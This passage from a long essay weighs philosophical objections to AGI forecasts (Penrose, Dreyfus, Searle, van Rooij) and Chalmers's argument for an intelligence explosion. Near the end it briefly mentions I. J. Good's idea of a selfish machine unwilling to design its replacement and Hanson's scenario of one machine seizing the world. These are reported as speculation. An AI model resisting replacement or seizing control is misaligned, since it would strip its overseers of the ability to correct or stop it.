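- But anything I can work out while assuming that I am F is a theorem of F′, and F′ can't prove its own Gödel sentence. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

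Chalmers blamed the second step. A reasoner who is certain that their own reasoning never goes wrong can derive a contradiction whether or not they are a machine, so the contradiction is no evidence about whether they are one. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), the philosopher Peter Koellner later constructed a formal system in which the argument can be stated precisely. He could prove Gödel's either/or claim in that system, but Penrose's argument failed.

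Even a sound version of Lucas's argument might not affect a forecast. Armstrong and colleagues observe that his conclusion sets no limit on what machines can do, and the only testable prediction they could draw from it was that self-reference would cause problems for advanced AI. A machine that could never assert its own Gödel sentence might still do every job in the economy. The argument affects a forecast date only if people use the non-computable ability it attributes to them in ordinary work.

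Penrose believed that a computer could never discover some things that are obvious to a human mathematician, according to Plus Magazine's review of his book. One of his examples was a chess position in which a barrier of pawns guarantees a draw. A computer of the time failed to see this because it only searched through sequences of moves.

This belief is hard to reconcile with Claude's contribution to Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof doesn't refute Lucas's narrower claim. It is written in Lean, so a formal system can prove the hypothesis, and Gödel's theorem is about sentences that a system can't prove.

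Penrose also allowed for AGI on a different kind of machine. He believed that the brain uses quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. Chalmers (2010) replies in *The Singularity* that engineers could then try to build machines that use those processes too. A forecaster who agreed with Penrose would have a reason to add decades to a predicted date, to allow time to work out the physics, but not to answer "never".

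### Dreyfus on skill

Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher, attacked AI research in *Alchemy and AI* (1965), a report for RAND, and later in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). The researchers he criticized were trying to write down the rules by which people think. Dreyfus argued that skilled people mostly don't follow rules. A learner driver may change gear at the speed the instructor gave, but an experienced driver responds to the road, the load and the sound of the engine without consulting a rule.

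He argued that adding more rules doesn't help, because each rule requires another to determine when it applies. People avoid this regress because their bodies, needs and lifetime of experience already give them a sense of what matters in a situation.

Dreyfus's predictions were better than those of most experts. Armstrong and colleagues call them astoundingly prescient for 1965, because he foresaw that computers would struggle with ambiguous language, context and recognizing objects. He also described a cycle in which early successes lead to grand claims, followed by unexpected difficulties and disappointment. Dreyfus had no background in computing, while Herbert Simon, who also made his twenty-year prediction in 1965, had helped found the field of AI.

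But Dreyfus went too far. He suggested that computers were near the limit of their abilities and that nobody could work directly towards building intelligent ones. He wrote that in the long run people would have to think of "non-digital automata". Two years later he lost a chess game to a program called Mac Hack.

Turing had given the best reply fifteen years before the RAND report. He agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every situation, including faults such as a traffic light showing red and green together. But he distinguished rules of conduct, which a person consciously follows, from laws of behaviour, which describe how a body works whether or not its owner knows them. People could lack a complete set of rules of conduct and still be governed by laws of behaviour. To show how hard such laws can be to find by observation, he described a small program he had written that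 answered one sixteen-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to work out its rules from its answers.

Modern neural networks fit his description. The computer follows exact rules of arithmetic, but the network learns its skill from examples, and nobody writes rules for that skill. Dreyfus had not ruled out something like this. Chalmers notes that Dreyfus denied that the brain is a system for following symbolic rules, but did not deny that it might be another kind of mechanical system.

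Dreyfus's remaining argument is that some know-how may be hard to acquire from text or from tasks that a computer can grade. Evidence from METR gives this some support, since its staff found that none of the tests designed by models were useful. Someone persuaded by Dreyfus today should probably expect machines to take longer to do jobs that people learn mainly through practice, such as running a hospital ward. This is a much weaker claim than he made in 1965, when he thought the whole approach was close to a dead end.

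### A proof that learning is too hard

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues offered a mathematical proof that nobody can create human-like AI by training it on data. They imagined an engineer with perfect data about human behaviour and any learning method that could possibly exist. The engineer wants a program A that produces a human-like response to a situation s slightly more often than chance would:

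P(A(s) is human-like) ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε

Here |B| is the number of possible responses, |Bₛ| is the number that would be human-like in situation s, and ε is a small margin that mustn't shrink too quickly as situations get longer. If 10 out of 1,000 possible responses are human-like, picking one at random succeeds 1% of the time, and the program has to do only a little better than that.

Van Rooij's team proved that if a method could always find such a program in a feasible time, then a large family of hard problems could also be solved in a feasible time. Almost all computer scientists believe this is impossible, though nobody has proved it. The team concluded that human-like AI is out of reach and that the systems companies are building can only be "decoys".

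In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning Is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto disputed the proof. The proof requires a method that works for any pattern of behaviour, including patterns as hard to learn as a secret code. Human behaviour is one pattern with many regularities, and real learning systems are better at finding some patterns than others. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour exactly and show that it is among the hard cases. Finding the shortest route for a delivery van is also infeasible in the worst case, but delivery firms routinely find good routes.

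The low target also counts against the conclusion. Language models already predict what people will write much better than chance, which would be surprising if the theorem applied to human language. A defender could answer that the difficulty grows with length, so predicting a page of text well is little evidence that a machine could predict a year of someone's life. That is possible, but the proof doesn't show it, and Guerzhoy's objection is strong enough that the theorem should hardly change a forecast. A machine could also qualify as HLMI by doing people's jobs without behaving like people.

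### Searle's Chinese room

Other critics don't accept performance, however good, as proof that a machine thinks. In 1949 the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said he wouldn't accept that a machine equals a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that nobody can check another person's feelings either, and that instead of arguing about it "it is usual to have the polite convention that everyone thinks". He imagined an examiner asking the machine why its sonnet compares someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day, and the machine answering sensibly. Examiners use such conversations to find out whether students understand a subject, so Turing thought Jefferson would probably accept the same evidence from a machine.

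In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program can't be enough for understanding. He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with English instructions for carrying out a program that could converse in Chinese as well as a native speaker. People would pass in questions in Chinese, and he would follow the instructions for matching one shape with another and pass out perfect answers. He would do everything a computer running the program does without understanding a word of the conversation.

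The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, as a neuron is only one part of a brain, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorize the instructions and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. His opponents say that his brain would then be running two minds, and that the English-speaking one would have no access to what the other understands.

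Armstrong and colleagues point out that whether this seems sensible or absurd depends largely on a person's intuitions. Intuitions about a man shuffling paper also may not apply to a real machine, because one exchange might take him thousands of years. Searle's argument, like Block's imaginary machine, shows that good answers don't logically guarantee understanding, but it doesn't establish that a machine with the right internal workings would lack it.

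None of this affects a forecast of performance, because Searle assumed that the program performs perfectly. Confusion arises partly because philosophers use "strong AI" for two claims. Searle used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* defines it as the possibility of building a machine with the same cognitive abilities as people. A reader who reads that Searle refuted strong AI might wrongly conclude that he gave a reason to expect AGI later.

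Armstrong and colleagues tried to derive a prediction from Searle's intuitions. If understanding makes human performance easier to achieve, and only brain-like material can understand, then a team building AI from such material should beat a team writing programs for ordinary computers. In 2014 they thought it was too early to judge the prediction. The most capable systems of 2026 still run on digital chips, which is evidence against it, though Searle never made the prediction himself.

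### Definitions by performance and by understanding

Nearly all published forecasts define their target by performance. Müller and Bostrom deliberately chose a definition based on behaviour when they coined the term HLMI for their survey. They avoided established terms such as "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" so that respondents wouldn't associate the questions with a particular camp. Chalmers also measures intelligence entirely by behaviour. He argues that systems producing apparently superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

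This is the right choice for anyone interested in jobs, science or military power. But it means that a date such as 2042 isn't a forecast of when machines will understand, even if a headline writer calls it the year machines will think like people.

If AGI must understand what it does as well as match human performance, a forecast may have no median date. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that machines will match human performance by 2034, and a 40% chance that such machines would understand what they were doing. Their chance of AGI by 2034 is then 20%. Even if they are certain that machines will eventually match human performance, their chance of AGI can never rise above 40%, so there is no year by which they think AGI is as likely as not.

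An objection to performance works differently, because it can be wrong. If q is the probability that machines will never match people, and F(t) is the forecast for the case in which they can, then

P(AGI by year t) = (1 − q) × F(t)

Suppose F(t) reaches 50% in 2034 and 75% in 2045, as in Scott Alexander's forecast. If q, the chance that Penrose or van Rooij has ruled AGI out, is 10%, F(t) must reach about 56% before the overall probability of AGI reaches 50%. That happens around 2036 if F(t) rises evenly between the two years. If q is 30%, the median moves to about 2043, and if q is 50% or more, there is no median. Philosophical doubt therefore changes the date little when it is modest, but it can matter more than any measurement of progress when it is strong.

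### What happens to "never"

Müller and Bostrom asked by what year HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and each question had a box marked "never". Two of the 170 respondents (1.2%) ticked it for a 10% chance, seven (4.1%) for 50% and 28 (16.5%) for 90%. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages.

Someone who ticked "never" for a 90% chance was saying that the probability would never get that high, and might still have expected HLMI by 2050. The last figure therefore doesn't mean that one in six experts thought HLMI impossible. Only the two people who ticked "never" for a 10% chance came close to ruling it out. If the respondents answered consistently, the average probability that the whole group gave to "never" lies between 4% and 18%.

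Leaving out the "never" answers barely affects the 50% date. If everyone answered, 163 people gave a year and seven said "never". Counting those seven as later than any year would move the median from halfway up the sorted list of years to 52% of the way up. The effect on the 90% date is larger, because only 142 people gave a year for it. Counting the other 28 the same way would move the median to 60% of the way up the list, which would be later than the published 2075. Müller and Bostrom reported the number of "never" answers, but people who quote 2075 seldom mention them.

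The omission also makes it harder to tell how philosophers influenced the result. One of the four groups had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI where Dreyfus was a keynote speaker, and Müller and Bostrom describe its members as often critical of claims about easy progress. The group's median date for a 50% chance was 2048, slightly earlier than the 2050 of the most-cited AI authors. Either philosophical scepticism had little effect on these people's dates, or the sceptics answered "never" and were left out of the median. The published count of "never" answers isn't divided by group, so readers can't tell which.

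Respondents may not have thought hard about which boxes they ticked. About 30 of them agreed elsewhere in the questionnaire that no method will ever contribute to building HLMI. At most seven of those ticked "never" when asked by what year HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, so the others apparently gave a year even though they also agreed that no method would help to build it.

The wording can also change how many people answer "never". At a 2006 conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth meeting, the organizers asked when machines would be able to simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who voted, 41% answered "never". Only 14% gave that answer to another question that day, about when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought. "Every other aspect" may have made people think of emotion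 or consciousness, which a question about doing jobs doesn't bring to mind. Müller and Bostrom, who published these results, got far fewer "never" answers when they used their definition based on performance.

Many forecasting questions don't allow for doubt that AGI will arrive. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist before asking what would follow it, so those who thought it impossible had to answer as if it would happen. The LEAP panel's forecast of 2050 excludes the 20% chance that its members will not agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Answers to such questions are useful as long as anyone who quotes them also states the condition.

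Respondents who share Vallor's view think the question is meaningless, so no answer suits them, not even "never". Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey in which 51% of AI researchers agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. Disagreeing is not the same as answering "never", because some of that 24% may think AGI is very likely but not certain.

### The receding target

People often stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Turing noticed in 1950 that when he told people how a machine might do something they had thought impossible, they were unimpressed, because they felt that any mechanical method must be "really rather base". The computer scientist Larry Tesler later defined intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. By that definition AGI can never arrive, and a forecaster who uses it without realizing will keep postponing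 the date however fast AI improves.

Raising the standard is sometimes justified. In the 1950s many researchers thought that a machine able to play chess at the highest level would need most of what makes people intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but it could only play chess. The researchers had been wrong about what chess requires, so it was reasonable to stop using it as a test of general intelligence. The same may now be happening with proofs of famous theorems.

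One way to tell learning from evasion is to check whether a critic wrote down in advance what would change their mind. Surveys that keep the same definition for years also give some protection, since respondents in 2016 and 2024 were asked about the same HLMI. Changing a target's name is less serious than changing its content, but it can still mislead. A system that passes the tests for Metaculus's "weakly general AI" will have met a target the site once called simply AGI, but many people will say it isn't AGI.

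### The claim that AGI already exists

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that the important step was from narrow systems to general ones. Earlier programs did one job each, while language models can discuss almost any subject, work in many languages and attempt tasks that nobody specifically trained them for. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared the models to ENIAC, the American electronic computer of 1945, which people now recognize as general-purpose even though later machines were far better.

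Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, took the argument further in *Does AI Already Have Human-Level Intelligence?* (*Nature*, 2026). They argued that it is unfair to demand that a machine be free of mistakes or expert in every subject, since no human is. They also argued that a machine should not need a body or have to work the way a brain does, and they appealed to Turing's standard, which language models now meet.

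People often do hold machines to a standard that no individual could meet. But a person of ordinary intelligence can take an unfamiliar job and become good at it over several months, an ability that a list of subjects and test scores leaves out. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new long-term memories under the definition of AGI that scores machines in ten mental domains. A model that retains little of what happened yesterday unless somebody supplies it again is a poor substitute for a colleague, even if it has broad knowledge.

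After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Gary Marcus, one of the many people who signed that definition, again denied that AGI had arrived. He has argued for years that language models are unreliable, make up facts and fail in unfamiliar situations in ways that no competent person would. Better scores don't resolve this objection, because a system can do very well on average and still be unsafe to use unsupervised for a patient's prescriptions.

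Marcus can't fairly be accused of simply moving the target. In 2022 he listed five things that he thought AI would not be able to do by 2029, and offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that it would manage no more than two of them:

- follow a film and explain what is going on in it
- do the same for a novel
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of faultless code from a description in ordinary language
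- translate any mathematical proof from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

The last of these looks much less safe since an OpenAI model translated the company's Navier–Stokes proof into Lean in 17 hours, though Marcus asked for a system that could translate any proof, not just one. The cooking task requires a robot body, which many definitions of AGI don't. Marcus wrote his list to settle the question, but people would still argue about which items matter.

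The claim that AGI exists is hard to sustain if AGI is defined by the work it can do. Ramez Naam estimates that OpenAI's own staff get an 80% success rate from its systems only on tasks of about 16 minutes. The systems are also far from able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The claim is reasonable if AGI is defined only as a wide range of intellectual ability, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about what the term should mean.

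In the Cybernews poll, which used a definition of that easier kind, 23 of the 103 researchers (22.3%) said that AGI already exists and another 3.9% said that it is impossible, as Playtech reports. Even if the sample were perfectly random, the true share for "already" could easily be anywhere from 15% to 31%. Only 5.9% thought that superintelligence exists, so most of those who answered "already" did not think machines had far surpassed human experts.

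"Already" answers distort an average as much as "never" answers do. The median in the Cybernews poll is near the beginning of the "three to five years" category when all 103 people are included. It moves near the end of that category when the 23 who think AGI already exists are excluded, although the other answers are unchanged.

AI Impacts has had less of this problem, because HLMI includes physical work and few people could think that it already exists. But the gamma curve that its analysts fit to each person's answers starts at zero on the day of the survey, so it can't represent "already", just as it can't represent "never". If a sizeable share of respondents come to believe that HLMI has arrived, the analysts will need a different curve or will have to leave those people out, as Müller and Bostrom left out the people who answered "never".

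## A singularity argument that needs no arrival date

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion starts with an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine would be better at it than any person. Good concluded that it could design even better machines and that human intelligence would fall far behind. Chalmers supplies a step that Good left out. People designed the machine, and it could design something better than people can, so it could design something better than itself. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones and didn't try to guess what principles they would use.

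This reasoning works the same way whether people build the first such machine in 1990 or 2190, so dropping Good's failed forecast doesn't change the argument. Good's *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) already contains the idea that people could set a good enough machine to work designing a better one, at which point an "explosion" would occur. Good also gave other dates. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he guessed that this would happen in 1978, and in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he expected the machine "within a few decades".

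The 1962 essay also describes how the explosion might start. Engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then of a baby, and then, for slightly more money, of the baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good saw that this could fail if machine intelligence had a ceiling. He thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling, but if there was one, he thought the main hope of an explosion would be specially bred human geniuses.

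A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley came up with a parody of the argument. Define a superteacher as someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Teaching teachers is one of those activities, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers retells this in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), his answer to 26 commentaries on his original paper. He objects that it is far from clear that we can teach a superteacher. The same doubt applies to Good's argument until someone gives a reason to think people can build an ultraintelligent machine, because defining one doesn't show that it can exist.

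### Which claims about the singularity depend on dates

People use "singularity" for several different ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), and gave each school a basic claim and a stronger one:

| School | Basic claim | Stronger claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change (Ray Kurzweil) | Technological change feeds on itself, so it speeds up | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive |
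| Event Horizon (Vernor Vinge) | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will be stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict what happens after that without being as intelligent as the new minds |
| Intelligence Explosion (Good and Yudkowsky) | Minds smarter than people can make themselves or their successors smarter still | Each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of similar size, and superintelligence follows quickly |

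Only the stronger claim of the Accelerating Change school yields arrival dates. Yudkowsky points out that it also conflicts with the stronger claims of the other two schools. Someone who extends today's computing trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, assumes that those machines are predictable and that they will do research no faster than people did.

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer who introduced the term "singularity", extended the trend in computer hardware and wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. If it hasn't arrived by 2031, that forecast will have failed, but his argument that such minds would be unpredictable doesn't depend on when they arrive.

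In 1996 Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, partly by extrapolating hardware trends, but he later gave up that date. He imagined human-level machines taking over the research that doubles computing speed every two years. Their first doubling would take two years. They would then think twice as fast, so the next would take one year, then six months, then three, and the infinite series adds up to four years. Chalmers notes that physical limits would end the process long before infinity. The four years begin whenever human-level AI arrives, so even this calculation needs a rate of progress but no starting date.

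Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete and stopped endorsing its date. The Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) still expected an intelligence explosion, but wrote that it didn't know exactly when the explosion would occur and that AI would probably need new insight rather than just faster hardware.

### Chalmers's premises

David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, wanted to put Good's reasoning in a form that critics could attack one step at a time. He defines three levels of machine intelligence in his 2010 paper:

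- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers then argues as follows:

- There will be AI, before long, absent defeaters.
- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
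- Therefore there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers calls the premises equivalence, extension and amplification, because machines first equal people, then go somewhat beyond them and finally go far beyond them. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. He found that only some sceptics tried to do this. He counted seven wholehearted sceptics among the people who wrote the 26 commentaries, and four of them never really engaged with the premises.

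### Centuries and decades

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. "Before too long" is one "before long" plus two "soon afters", which he describes as within centuries, give or take an extra century. He thinks years might be a reasonable reading of "soon after", but chose decades to be cautious.

Chalmers was much more cautious about the arrival of AI than Good, Vinge or Kurzweil because in 2010 he thought that software was the main obstacle and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, which made hardware trends a poor guide. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but gave it a better than even chance before 2100. If it arrives in 2030, that will be earlier than he expected, but it won't affect his argument, which allows centuries for it to arrive.

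The AI researcher Igor Aleksander made the common objection that human-level AI must be far off because existing AI was so limited. Chalmers replied that this casts doubt on arrival within years, and perhaps within decades, but hardly on arrival within centuries. Much of the dispute over AGI dates is therefore irrelevant to his first premise, which people can accept whether they expect AGI in 2030 or 2130.

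The argument still needs its time limit, "within centuries", because without it an objection from the economist Robin Hanson would be much harder to answer. Hanson said the conclusion was too weak to matter, because human intelligence was growing anyway. Average IQ scores had been rising by three points a decade, a trend known as the Flynn effect, and culture had been developing too. Hanson thought that, given enough time, these would lead to AI++ without any machine explosion. Chalmers answered that Hanson had ignored the time limit. Three points a decade is 90 points in 300 years, which might produce people at the level of AI+ but would fall far short of the gap between a person and a mouse. Hanson thought economic and cultural growth would speed up enough to close that gap, but Chalmers found no argument for so large an acceleration.

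### Defeaters

A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. For example, a nuclear war could destroy the technology needed. People could lose interest, or people or machines could decide that a singularity would be bad and block the research. Good described one possible defeater in 1962, which was that a selfish machine might not want to design its replacement. He proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

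Chalmers's argument could still be wrong despite the qualification "absent defeaters," which can seem to cover anything that might stop superintelligence from arriving. He defines a defeater more narrowly, as something that blocks a capacity that already exists. If human-level machines tried to design better ones and couldn't, because intelligence has an upper limit or the problem gets too hard, one of his premises would be false, since no defeater would have intervened.

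Chalmers acknowledges that the definition doesn't settle whether a shortage of resources counts as a defeater or means that the capacity never existed. Suppose machines could design a superintelligence, but building it would take more electricity than the world can generate. A critic could say this refutes the argument, even though Chalmers could class it as an unfavourable circumstance.

Vinge thought that a decision not to build such machines would fail. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a country forbidding it would only ensure that someone else got it first. He concluded that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." This claim is stronger than Chalmers's, because Vinge thought that even governments in deadly fear of the outcome could not prevent it. It is also much less secure than the rest of his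 argument, because he supported it with a general view of human competition.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed creating a defeater on purpose by building an "AI Nanny", an AI+ system that would stop anyone from building more AI+ until people understood the risks better. Chalmers thought the idea deserved serious consideration, but he expected a nanny to be harder to build than an ordinary system of the same intelligence, so somebody would probably build a more intelligent system without the restraints first.

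Chalmers doesn't estimate how likely defeaters are. When the philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that disease, environmental destruction or weapons might destroy humanity first, Chalmers was content to conclude only that there will be a singularity if nothing like that happens. That is consistent, but his argument becomes a forecast only when someone adds a probability that no defeater will occur.

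### Emulating the brain

Chalmers gives two arguments that people will build human-level AI. The one he relies on most concerns brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour:

- The human brain is a machine.
- We will be able to emulate this machine before long.
- If we emulate it, there will be AI.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a system of parts that interact according to laws, as the parts of every other organ seem to. A person could deny that the brain is a machine by holding that the mind has a nonphysical part that affects behaviour and that nobody can reproduce. Chalmers has some sympathy for the idea that consciousness is nonphysical, but he sees little evidence for the much stronger claim that the mind has such a part, though he doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled. Dreyfus and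 Penrose accept that the brain could be some kind of machine.

The claim that people will be able to emulate the brain is harder to defend. Chalmers bases it partly on the idea that a simulation can copy physical processes as closely as anyone likes. Even if that is true, it shows only that emulation is possible in principle. A simulation of every atom in a brain might take more computing power than anybody will ever have. So the argument works only if a much coarser simulation is good enough and people find out which details they can leave out.

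When the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky objected that the brain might be too complex to emulate soon, Chalmers gave a rough schedule. He expected that by the end of this century researchers would be able to simulate individual brain cells, their connections and how those connections change. He allowed another century for the remaining details inside neurons and the brain's overall organization, and a third for the body and its surroundings. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had suggested in an earlier report that emulation might be possible within decades, but Chalmers doubted this.

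Chalmers admits that his "seat-of-the-pants estimates are not science". His argument still includes a forecast with dates, but the margin is so wide that large errors barely affect it. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop at which some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's power. Others thought single neurons might be so powerful that computers were up to ten billion times too weak. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, computers would close the smaller gap in 15 years and the larger one in 50. That 35-year difference would ruin a prediction of a particular decade, but it is a small part of the three centuries Chalmers allows. The larger gap would matter if hardware stopped improving, in which case Vinge thought there might be no singularity.

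The remaining step, from an emulation to AI, is easier because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, which sets Searle's objection aside. Other critics feared that an isolated brain would lack a body and a culture. Chalmers replied that engineers could give the emulation a robot body and intelligent company, or simulate its surroundings too, which would take more computing power.

### Repeating what evolution did

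The other argument for human-level AI is based on evolution, which produced human-level intelligence without having intelligence or foresight. People have both, so they should be able to do the same, and much faster.

Evolution took hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of organisms, which nobody could simulate in detail. Chalmers points out that an artificial process only has to produce an intelligent system and could take a quite different route. He has no proof that such a shortcut exists, but would be surprised if it didn't.

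Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute, raised the subtler problem that our own existence may tell us little about how easily intelligence evolves, or about whether engineers could repeat the process. Suppose that intelligence evolves on only one suitable planet in a billion. Everyone who wonders about its origin would still live on a planet where evolution had succeeded, so we would observe what we do now even if that success took extraordinary luck.

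Chalmers has two answers. One relies on the self-indication assumption, a rule that favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. If intelligence evolves easily, there should be many more intelligent beings, so by this rule our existence is evidence that it does. Someone who rejects the rule has no reason to be reassured by this answer.

His other answer is better. Octopuses became fairly intelligent on a separate branch of evolution, and humans could have existed whether or not that happened. Octopus intelligence is therefore evidence that doesn't depend on our own luck. But octopuses are far less intelligent than humans, so they show at most that the early stages of evolving intelligence are easy, and the last stage could still have needed extraordinary luck.

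Chalmers considered these doubts serious enough to make the evolutionary argument secondary. He needs only one sound argument for human-level AI, and he thinks emulation provides it. Since then, AI has advanced mainly through machine learning, which he had listed as another possible route. That progress is now more direct evidence that human-level AI is possible than either of his arguments. It has also led forecasters to choose earlier dates, so changes in the forecasts can still affect the case for his first premise.

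### How much a date can change the conclusion

Some invented numbers show how large that effect might be. The probability of reaching AI++ by Chalmers's route is

P(AI++) = P(AI) × P(AI+, given AI) × P(AI++, given AI+)

where everything is within his time limits and assumes no defeaters. None of the figures below comes from Chalmers or from a survey:

| Case | AI arrives | AI leads to AI+ | AI+ leads to AI++ | AI++ |
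|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Survey date for HLMI moves from 2061 to 2042 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Serious doubt that such machines are possible | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.28 |

In this example, the 19-year change in the AI Impacts survey date raises the probability of superintelligence by only three percentage points, while doubt about whether human-level machines are possible lowers it by 22 points. The change in date matters much more to anyone planning a career.

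Even the three points may be an overestimate. Suppose AI is possible and has the same chance of arriving each year until it does. It then has about a 99% chance of arriving within 300 years if the median wait is 45 years, as in the 2016 survey, and almost a 100% chance if the median wait is 18 years, as in the 2024 survey. The earlier date therefore adds about one percentage point. Any further rise has to come from greater confidence that AI is possible, which progress in the technology may also provide.

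If human-level AI were certain, the conclusion's probability would rise only to 0.56, because the other two premises would still be in doubt. Someone who sees a new model and becomes convinced that AGI is two years away has learned little about whether AGI would produce something far more intelligent. How AI is built might matter more than the year it arrives. Chalmers thinks that engineers could probably keep improving a system built by machine learning, whereas a better brain emulation would only be a more faithful copy of a brain.

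If the chance of avoiding defeaters is 0.8, the starting figure of 0.50 falls to 0.40. Other routes to AI++ raise it, since the formula leaves out human brains enhanced by drugs, surgery or implants, and simpler machines that learn to improve themselves before they reach human level. The calculation is useful for comparing the effects of different doubts, but nobody has evidence good enough to treat 0.50 as a forecast. Chalmers's argument relies much more on what machines can become, and much less on dates, than Vinge's or Kurzweil's forecasts do.

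### What the argument leaves undecided

Chalmers's paper defines terms such as AI+ and AI++ only by comparing amounts of intelligence, and some critics objected that the terms had no proper definition. Nobody has a scale that can measure the distance from a mouse to a human genius and mark off the same distance beyond the genius. The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubted that people could devise a fair scale, since any human measure would be biased towards human abilities. Chalmers replied that a biased measure would still capture something people care about, so a machine far ahead on it would matter.

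He also gives a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. He assumes that some capacity G amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more G are at least proportionately better at creating systems with more G. He also assumes that people can create systems with more G than they have themselves, and that some capacity H that people care about keeps rising when G rises far enough. For example, G might be programming skill and H some kind of reasoning. If all this holds and no defeater intervenes, G will explode, and so will H.

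This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the word "intelligence" is too vague, but it leaves much to be shown, because each choice of G and H needs its own evidence. A machine could become vastly better at programming, for example, without becoming any wiser. Chalmers thinks an explosion is more plausible in the capacity to do science than in the capacity to be happy.

Chalmers argued that future machines might have so much more power than people that ordinary contracts and laws would give people little protection. In a later objection, *When Is “Soon”?*, Hanson answered that this makes sense if one machine takes over the world in a weekend, but not if growth merely speeds up. Even if the next 300 years brought as much change as the last 100,000, each generation would still be about as powerful as the one before it, and neighbouring generations have always managed to live together. He thinks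 Chalmers should either admit that he has a sudden takeover in mind or explain why the same dangers arise without one.

Hanson compares it to having cancer. A patient cares whether the disease will kill them before doctors find a cure, or before their children have grown up. A tumour that grows ten times as fast might be less frightening if medical research goes a hundred times as fast. Similarly, "within decades" could mean that the move from AI to AI++ takes two years, less time than many governments need to pass a law, or sixty years, longer than most careers. A government can't learn from Chalmers's argument which of these to prepare for.

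Chalmers can partly answer Hanson from his own definitions, which allow centuries for human-level AI to arrive but only decades for each step after that. A person could therefore live through the whole change from machines that equal people to machines as far above people as people are above mice. That is much faster than Hanson's gradual growth over 300 years, though not necessarily fast enough to make laws and contracts useless. Hanson is right that the danger depends on how fast the machines improve compared with how fast everything else adapts.

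The argument is just as unhelpful for setting priorities. If the illustrative 0.50 is spread evenly over 300 years, superintelligence has less than a 2% chance of arriving in any given decade. If it is spread evenly over the next twenty years, the chance is 25% per decade. Both forecasts fit the argument's conclusion, but only the second gives someone a strong reason to rewrite this year's budget.

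Some of the commentators thought there were better things to worry about. The AI researcher Drew McDermott named environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war, and Dennett named our dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that with even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which would leave thousands free to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment. His request is modest and sensible, but it depends on a probability and a period. Anyone asking for a hundred thousand people instead of a hundred would need to argue for a higher probability or a nearer date.

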